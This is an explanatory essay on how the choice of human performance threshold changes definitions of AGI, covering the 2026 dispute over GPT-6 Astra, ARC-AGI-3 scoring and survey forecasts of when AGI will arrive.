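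That is a good reason to compare AI with skilled workers, but a weak one for demanding performance at the 90th or 99th percentile. Most lawyers who are below the median for their profession still have clients. Many employers would also accept somewhat worse work at a hundredth of the cost. A system could therefore displace a large part of a profession without equalling its best members.

The other main argument is that the largest benefits and dangers would come from abilities that no person has. A machine as good as a typical biologist adds to the supply of biologists, but one that understands cells better than anyone could find treatments no biologist would think of, or weapons no one knows how to counter. For this reason, OpenAI called for inspections and audits of efforts above a high capability threshold in *Governance of superintelligence*, and warned that applying similar standards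 to technology far below that threshold would water down the focus on the systems above it.

One difficulty with these definitions is that a system can have an extraordinary ability without meeting them. Genewein and colleagues list results from existing AI, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids pushed by an outside force, can break down in finite time. In another case, AI found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that let a user with limited access take over a computer, and drafted patches for them. An attacker could use the same skill to find flaws and exploit them. Neither result required a system that beats experts at virtually everything, so a regulator that waited for one would have missed these abilities. A test for hacking ability would be more useful for catching this risk than any definition of AGI.

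A high threshold may also be reached too late to serve as a warning. If rules apply only once a system outperforms whole research fields, developers will have had to manage every less capable system without those rules. Someone worried about this could keep the high threshold for describing the greatest dangers and use a lower one to decide when precautions should start.

### Giving up the human yardstick

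Some researchers think that both the low and the high thresholds measure the wrong thing. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human abilities are too narrow to count as general, as Majumdar also argues. In their view, evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and recognising objects, and people fail to notice their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. He is good at chess by human standards, but ordinary computers now play far better, and it isn't especially hard to write a program that beats him.

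Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, since "general" has a different meaning in each. The limits matter more for forecasting what AI will do, because every real machine has them too.

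Goldfeder and colleagues hold that a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They argue that the Charter's wording isn't general, because it covers only valuable work, and that nobody could assess it without testing a system on an ever-growing set of tasks. They instead propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. They measure progress by how fast the system acquires new skills.

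This definition has an advantage over a list of skills, because a system that has only memorised test answers will be slow on a new task. However, it still sets a very high human standard, since the system must become able to exceed people at everything they do. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't say how quickly it must learn.

Measuring speed of learning also requires choosing which tasks count and how to combine them. Suppose one system learns nine tasks in a day each and a tenth in 1,000 days, while another needs 50 days for every task. The first has the better median (1 day against 50) but the worse mean (about 101 days against 50). An evaluator would also have to choose whether to count days, training examples or electricity. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined, but mention economic value and societal agreement as possible ways to define it.

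Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, partly because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single method is best for every possible problem. The theorem has little bearing on the problems people care about, which have a lot of structure in common. Skill at programming, for example, helps a system with mathematics and data analysis. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several related tasks together can help, but stress that unrelated tasks compete for a system's capacity. Researchers therefore need experiments, rather than a definition, to determine how much a system should specialise.

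Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart make a different objection in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that definitions of AGI contain social and political values, which people overlook when they treat choosing a definition as a technical matter. The Charter's definition, for example, counts only economically valuable work, so it gives weight to selling advertisements and none to raising one's own children. A standard based on well-educated adults likewise treats what schools teach as central to intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* calls for more people to take part in deciding what kinds of machine intelligence are worth building.

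In a 2025 paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and a larger group urged researchers to set more specific goals and warned that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. Definitions of AGI involve values, but so do standards for safe cars and clean water, and people still need standards. However, safety standards usually come from public bodies that have to justify them, while AI companies and their employees wrote many of the AGI definitions in use. Altman and Brockman partly concede this point in their November proposal, where they say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they have not said who would check that companies respect the decision.

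## Uneven abilities and the claim that AGI has arrived

An average-human threshold is hard to apply to current AI models because their abilities don't rise and fall together, as people's tend to. The models are far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. Suppose evaluators compare a system with a reference population on ten tasks and find it at these percentiles: 99.9, 99, 99, 97, 95, 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20.

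In this invented example, the mean is 78, and the system passes the median on eight of the ten tasks. That makes it AGI if the definition requires median performance on "most tasks", but not if the threshold is nine in ten. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the system is AGI, as they could with a real system.

| Level required | Tasks on which the system reaches it | AGI by "most tasks"? | AGI by "nine in ten"? |
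|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 8 | Yes | No |
| 90th percentile | 6 | Yes | No |
| 99th percentile | 3 | No | No |

The system reaches the 90th percentile on most tasks, but it reaches the 50th on fewer than nine in ten. An "expert" definition of AGI can therefore be easier to satisfy than an "average human" one, if it requires that level on a smaller share of tasks.

Averaging the scores doesn't help much. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a mean lets strengths hide weaknesses, and proposes a measure that rewards balance. For example, the harmonic mean, a standard formula that low values pull down sharply, gives the invented system 60, compared with 78 for the ordinary mean. Lifting the worst task from the 20th percentile to the 50th adds 3 points to the ordinary mean and 13 to the harmonic mean.

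If the developers then raise the two weak tasks to the 50th percentile and nothing else changes, the system meets the average-human threshold on all ten tasks, but it is already at the 90th percentile or above on six of them. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind likewise expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things. Stricter coverage makes the effect stronger, because the system's other abilities have longer to improve while its worst one catches up. The term "average-human AGI" can suggest an ordinary colleague, but developers will probably never build a system like that.

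### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman's "AGI era" remark at the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September set off a public dispute about a system with this kind of uneven profile. According to Information Age, he expected people to look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, perhaps with this model, and he particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a user's computer.

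Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further on Sunday 6 September. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, crediting Astra and promising 400,000 more of his company's processors. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. He based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026), which suggests that both were meant to sell chips. He was more precise in 2024. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu, he said then that if AGI meant passing almost every test designed for humans, AI might do so within five years.

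Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester, which quotes him in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, agreed that Huang's post sounded like marketing but also criticised Marcus. Marcus had helped to write the definition in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, then answered Huang with a list of ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

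On 10 September, AGI Society published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the fullest attempt to check the claim. The Society noted that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Some are old thought experiments, such as Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and the Wozniak coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Others are working benchmarks for video games, robots or self-driving cars. The list also includes the ten tasks from Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, where success on at least eight would count as strong evidence of generality.

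Much of the comparison lacks results for Astra. For the imitation game, and for a test of whether a program can originate something its designers cannot explain, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Combining the best results of several systems can suggest an even range of abilities that no single system has. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified it.

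### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

The best evidence for the claim is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. Few other tests of AI include such a careful comparison with ordinary people. For its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation recruited 458 members of the public in San Francisco and gave each of them one attempt at games they had never seen.

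The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the system took, and squares the result. A system that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, so finishing four of a game's five levels earns at most two-thirds of the marks. A system could score 63% without failing any game, by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline.

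ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories into summaries. With it, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The harness mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra reached 96.7% with the adapted harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

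OpenAI had been arguing for such a change since July. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders reported that retaining the reasoning and summarising the history raised an older model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepted part of the argument. He ruled out any harness built around the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

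The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, and the foundation still believes that a future AGI should manage with it. Comparing scores across the two setups is a common mistake. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

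The human baseline is also a higher standard than its name suggests, because it is the median number of actions among players who completed a level and excludes everyone who got stuck. In the foundation's figures for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. On 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished, so the median player would have failed most of the 25. The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, which is true of people collectively, because at least two players beat each one. Some of the failures may reflect the time limit, since participants got through about nine games in 90 minutes.

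Bigio and Sanders estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored its 62.7% on a separate set of games that the foundation does not publish, so the comparison is rough, but Astra probably beats the average person at ARC-AGI-3 even in the less favourable setup. The argument over harnesses may not matter if the threshold for AGI is average human performance.

Astra is still not AGI by the foundation's own definition, which requires a system to learn everything people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the complexity of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed by the compact symbolic notes the model used to keep track of each game. He considered this a real advance but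 wanted to know how robust the ability was, and he expected the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks.

### Weaker results on office work

Marcus's expectation fits the other scores that the AGI Society collected from OpenAI. All the results in this table are for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
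| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through a command line | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

Astra does best on problems with a definite answer and worst on long, loosely specified office routines. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model state-of-the-art at professional work. These figures are compatible with that claim, since no earlier model did better, but Astra still falls well short of a full score.

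These percentages are not percentiles, so they don't show how Astra ranks against people. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench would be above the median if the typical office worker scored 30%, and far below it if that worker scored 90%. Comparing Astra with people requires giving people the same tasks under similar conditions, as the ARC Prize Foundation did. Benchmark designers also deliberately choose hard tasks to leave models room to improve, so a low score may show only that the tasks are hard.

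OpenAI's GDPval test would help because it compares a model's work with that of professionals on tasks from their own occupations, which is close to the Charter's standard of economically valuable work. EconoTimes (October 2026) noted that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra.

### The November models

OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The new model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score again required the adapted setup. With the standard harness, the model scored 70.3%, according to a figure from the foundation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Its predecessor scored about eight points lower.

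The foundation's list shows rivals close behind on ARC-AGI-3, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. On a broader index of tests, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above the September model but behind Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra led in robotics and in building interactive 3D scenes, while Claude Fable 5.2 led in factual knowledge. If the September model was AGI, at least three companies probably had AGI by mid-November.

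The ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues fits the average-human dispute best, but the project's website has no score for either version of Astra. It lists 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, which was weakest at storing new long-term memories. Astra's results are indirect evidence that memory still matters, since software that preserves the model's reasoning adds 37 points to its ARC-AGI-3 score. But the ARC results don't show whether Astra can remember last month's work, which is much harder than carrying a train of thought through one game.

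### Which definitions does Astra meet?

| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone, at any level | Yes | Chatbots could already attempt an open-ended range of tasks in 2023 |
| "Emerging AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Yes | The 2023 chatbots already qualified |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Unsettled, but plausible | Nobody has compared it with skilled adults across most cognitive tasks |
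| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Unsettled | No published score |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Unsettled, but doubtful | It requires a months-long search that finds no weak point |
| OpenAI's Charter | Probably not | Physical work counts, so the system would need to outperform people at nearly all desk work |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | No | Astra does not outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything |

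The claim that AGI has arrived holds most clearly under definitions that set no performance level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. He and Peter Norvig had announced AGI's arrival on similar grounds in 2023, three years before Brockman did.

People who reject the claim do so for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. His objection is about the range of tasks Astra can do, and it defeats the claim only if AGI has to succeed at everything. Ben Goertzel's objection is about how well it performs. He has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that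 it lacks a creative spark. Yet a system that could do whatever a leading AI researcher does, but faster, would be far above the average human. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the way the models learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first. By that standard, no score would be enough if the system had needed too much data to reach it.

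Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doubts that anyone can settle whether AGI has arrived, because no definition is stable enough to test against. That is true of OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but too pessimistic about "Competent AGI" and the ten-ability test, which mostly need better measurement. To help fill that gap, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, which runs data-science competitions, offered $200,000 for new tests of five of DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties, the ones for which existing tests were weakest, according to Huxiu.

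### Why definitions diverge near the goal

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considers the term AGI almost useless. One person may use it to mean a 2025 chatbot with access to tools, and another to mean a system that could run civilisation without humans. She expects AGI to look in hindsight like "a fuzzy cloud" with no single moment of arrival. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that definitions diverge more as the goal gets nearer.

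Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is partly a matter of perspective. Suppose someone in 2002 expected AI to meet the loosest definition in 2023 and the strictest in 2040. Both dates were decades away, so the difference hardly mattered and one word could cover both. In 2026, the same person would have to say that AGI arrived three years ago by the loosest definition and is fourteen years away by the strictest. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, compares this to travelling to New York for a holiday. Travellers who are far away agree on the direction, but once they reach Times Square they have to decide which theatre they meant.

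Likewise, in the ten-task example, a system below the 20th percentile on every task fails every definition that requires median performance or better. A system that beats every human on every task passes all of those definitions except the ones that compare AI with whole groups of experts. People who use these definitions can disagree about whether a system is AGI only when its performance falls between these two levels. Uneven abilities lengthen the period of possible disagreement, because a system may pass the loosest definition many years before its worst ability catches up.

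Irving's point therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the essay's title. Widespread disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is evidence that AI has met some of the definitions or come close. It is little evidence of when AI will meet the strict ones, because that depends on how fast its weakest abilities improve. Some of the disagreement would also exist however far off AGI was, since Huang sells chips and Marcus has a bet on the outcome.

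## How the threshold moves the forecast date

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how forecasters define it. The clearest evidence is an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports that their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116.

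### Every task or every occupation

One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which is reached when unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

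AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to forecast dates for either tasks or occupations, and received 1,714 usable answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. Because the assignment was random, the occupations group is very unlikely to have been more sceptical about AI by chance, so the 69-year gap must come almost entirely from the questions.

The performance level can't explain the gap, because both questions compare machines with "human workers". Judging by coverage, full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, because occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The forecasts put it later, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. If the two questions describe the same event, they write, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, meaning it comes from how the question is asked.

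The questions differed in two other ways. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before people estimated when all labour would be automated, they had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs.

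Some of the gap may still reflect a real difference in what people thought a machine would have to do. A surgeon decides which procedures a patient needs, combines them and deals with whatever goes wrong, and a respondent might count all this as part of the job without thinking of it as a task. In the paper's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may have had physical work in mind when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Others may have predicted when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions. Anyone who read the occupations question in any of these ways was predicting a harder milestone. Physical work is probably not the main reason, though, since the jobs respondents most often named as among the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, followed by science.

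Other answers in the survey also suggest that framing matters a great deal. The combined forecasts put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than that of "every task", although both jobs are made of tasks. They also put a solution to a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away and every task 24 years away. These combined dates can't all be right, although each respondent may have been consistent, since different people answered these questions.

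The answer format also changed the forecast. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The rest gave the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. For "every task", the 50% point was 17 years away among those who named years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities.

The year 2116 is also a poor guide to what a typical researcher thought. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that many respondents put the chance of full automation by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, while many others put it near 100%. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities, and 2116 is the year when that average passes 50%. Among the people who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations, still a 50-year gap.

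Adamczewski recommends pooling the answers to both questions, partly because readers tend to remember only one of the two results. Pooling gives a 50% date of 2073. Of seven works from 2024 that cited either date, six gave only the date for tasks. Someone who reads that "experts expect AGI by 2047" has therefore seen only the earlier of the survey's two dates.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. In October 2025, *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) described those results as "coming soon", but the 2023 figures still appear to be the latest available. They are now old for this subject. OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, came about 24 years earlier than the 2023 survey's forecast.

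### Metaculus's two checklists

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, avoids some of this vagueness by using lists of tests. Its questions about "weakly general AI" and "general AI" each require a single unified system to pass four tests.

| Area | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
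| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on exam questions from 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
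| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The range shown on the site was September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. About 1,800 people had forecast the first date and about 1,900 the second.

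The weak checklist is supposed to contain only tasks that a typical graduate can do easily. The conversation, pronoun and video game tasks roughly fit that description. The SAT task is a less clear fit because it requires a score well above the median, although people who go on to graduate probably score higher than most. Overall, the checklist sets an average-human threshold but covers a rather narrow range of tasks.

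The stronger checklist instead uses tests that are "all completable by at least some humans", according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question. A typical graduate could hold the conversation and, with patience, build the model car, but most could not pass the programming test, and hardly any could score 75% in all 57 subjects, which include law and medicine.

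GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics suggest that written exams are no longer the obstacle for AI. The later date for general AI probably depends mostly on the model car and the two-hour interrogation, the two tests an ordinary graduate could pass. Robotics seems to account for much of the three-year gap. If so, the gap comes much more from adding a physical task than from raising the human standard.

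Another drawback of checklists is that somebody has to run the tests. In March 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2026. Nineteen months later it had slipped to September 2027, even though AI had improved a great deal. One likely explanation is that the question requires a system that someone has "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and AI companies have little reason to enter their models in an old-fashioned Turing test or to keep SAT papers out of the training data. A forecaster could therefore believe that existing models have all the required abilities and still give a date years away.

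The forecast date for the stronger version has instead moved earlier. Grace and colleagues report that Metaculus's median date for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

### The 90th percentile of professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also includes superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the panel forecast AGI under a demanding definition, as described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

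- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

In the notation used earlier, *q* is 90, *P* is the professionals in each occupation, and *T* is useful non-physical work. The coverage *k* is 90% of the tasks in each occupation, which is much stricter than 90% of all tasks. Suppose there are 500 such occupations with equal numbers of tasks, and a system can do every task in 499 of them but none in the last. It covers 99.8% of all tasks but doesn't qualify as AGI under this definition.

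The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, and the median forecaster in each group gave that an 80% chance. News reports and readers can easily overlook this condition, but it changes the median dates by several years. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%.

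The experts' other figures allow a rough estimate of the date without the assumption that AGI comes before 2100. With that assumption, they gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, which makes 60% overall. The overall chance therefore passes 50% about halfway between 2050 and 2065, in 2057 or 2058. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers, but it is more comparable to the researchers' 2047 or Metaculus's 2030, which are also not conditional on AGI arriving by a deadline.

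The panel was also predicting its own future opinion, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. A panelist who expects colleagues to be hard to convince should give a later date than the one on which they expect a system to meet the definition. The dispute over Astra suggests that this delay could be long, but the panel could also agree before any system meets the definition, if an impressive one persuaded enough panelists.

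In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be a superhuman threshold. Panelists presumably used the fuller definition in the main text, which sets an expert threshold, but the footnote shows how easily a summary can turn an expert threshold into a superhuman one.

Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimated the pace of progress. It also forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a reason to expect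 the same panel would give earlier dates today, though being too cautious about software over eight months doesn't show that 2050 is too late for every desk job.

### How much of the spread the threshold explains

The 50% dates in these forecasts run from 2027 to 2116, but harder definitions don't always have later dates. The survey's "every task" definition is harder than the Forecasting Research Institute's in that it includes physical work, allows no exceptions, and requires machines to be cheaper than people rather than up to five times as expensive. The Institute's definition is more demanding mainly in naming the 90th percentile. Yet its experts gave a later date, even though they made their forecasts two and a half years after the survey, following a period of rapid progress.

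Comparisons that hold most things constant are more informative. For each one, the table gives the change in the 50% date, or in the median date for Metaculus and the Institute's panel.

| What differs | What stays the same | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| Every occupation instead of every task | Survey and pool of researchers (2023) | 69 years later |
| 99% of human tasks instead of 90% | Survey and respondents (2018) | 25 years later |
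| Giving probabilities instead of naming years | Milestone ("every task") and survey | 17 years later |
| Asking in 2023 instead of 2022 | Wording | 13 years earlier for tasks, 48 for occupations |
| Undergraduate education in Asia instead of elsewhere | Milestone ("every task") and survey | 11 years earlier |
| General AI instead of weakly general AI | Website and day (October 2026) | 3 years later |
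| Superforecasters instead of experts | Definition and survey (2026) | 3 years earlier |

The 2018 figures come from *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which surveyed people at three AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and a 50% chance that it could do 99% of them within 50 years, so adding nine percentage points of tasks doubled the forecast time. This is the best evidence that part of a definition can have a large effect on forecasts by itself, because the same people answered both questions and the wording barely changed. But it concerns the share of tasks AI can do rather than how well it does them.

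Cost limits probably matter less. If the cost of running a system with a given ability halves every year, a system that costs five times as much as a worker will cost the same as the worker after about 2.3 years. Allowing the higher cost would bring the date forward by that much. The effect of requiring physical work is harder to estimate. It may explain most of the three years between Metaculus's two questions, but forecasters who think robotics will lag far behind software would put the difference at decades.

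None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the performance level. Metaculus changes the tests along with the standard, the 2023 survey uses the same vague standard in both questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute used only one percentile. Shane Legg's estimate of three to six years between minimal and full AGI comes closest to a direct estimate, but it is one person's view, and his two definitions differ in the range of tasks they cover as well as in performance level.

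Raising the threshold also delays the forecast date more for people who expect AI to improve slowly. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI has to improve by 4 units to match the median professional and by 5 to match the 90th percentile. If one expects a unit of progress every year and the other expects a unit every five years, the higher threshold adds one year to the first forecast and five years to the second.

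A reasonable estimate is that raising the threshold from average human to expert, with everything else fixed, adds a few years for people who expect rapid progress and perhaps a decade or more for those who don't. That could explain a good part of the 17 to 20 years between Metaculus's date for general AI and the dates from the Institute's panel, although the two groups of forecasters also differ, and the Institute's dates would be even later without the condition about 2100. The threshold can't explain the gap between 2047 and 2116, because the stated level of performance was the same for both dates. To measure its effect, a survey would have to randomly assign respondents to forecast when AI will match the median, 90th-percentile or 99th-percentile professional, and keep the tasks, cost limit and judges the same.

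## How far it is from average human to superhuman

Current forecasts put superhuman AI anywhere from a few months to about ten years after AI that roughly matches people. A longer interval makes the choice of threshold matter more and gives people more time to learn from early mistakes. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum discussion, describes the interval as the time between AI capable enough to affect the economy and AI capable enough to threaten human survival.

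### The human range as a narrow band

The best-known argument for a short interval comes from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky, in *My Childhood Role Model*, notes that intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein because people deal socially only with other people. On a scale of all possible minds, he puts the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein near one end, with the last two almost touching. The argument has four steps:

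1. All human brains share one design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ by minor genetic "engine tweaks". A chimp's brain is much further from either.
2. Since the designs are so similar, turning a machine at the lower human level into one at the higher level should take little work compared with reaching the lower level at all.
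3. The human level has no special significance for a machine, so developers have no technical reason to slow down when they get there.
4. AI will therefore spend many years below the human range and then cross it quickly.

In a TED talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, Bostrom imagined that AI would need years of hard work to get from mouse to chimp to village idiot, then overtake the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that this last step might take "one month or some similarly short period".

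The second step is the weakest, because a small difference in design can be very hard to find. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that a machine usually gets worse when a random part breaks but rarely gets better when a random part is added. Harmful mutations enter the human population in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if improving a brain were extremely difficult. A brain-dead person often has nearly the same brain architecture as a healthy person, yet nobody would conclude that an AI only as capable as the brain-dead person was close to matching the healthy one.

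People also differ a great deal in what they achieve. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts draws only a modest conclusion from such figures. If people would vary widely no matter how hard it is to improve brains, we can't use that variation to predict how fast AI will pass them.

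The narrow-band picture also assumes that every mind can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that some predictions of an intelligence explosion depend on this assumption. Such a scale is hard to apply to current models, which would rank above Einstein on some tasks and below the village idiot on others.

### How long machines took in the past

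AI Impacts tested the argument against history by estimating how long machines took to cross the human range on particular tasks.

| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the highest human rating (2006) | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner (about 1956) | Close to the best player (1994) | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Best player (2017) | More than 30 years |
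| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
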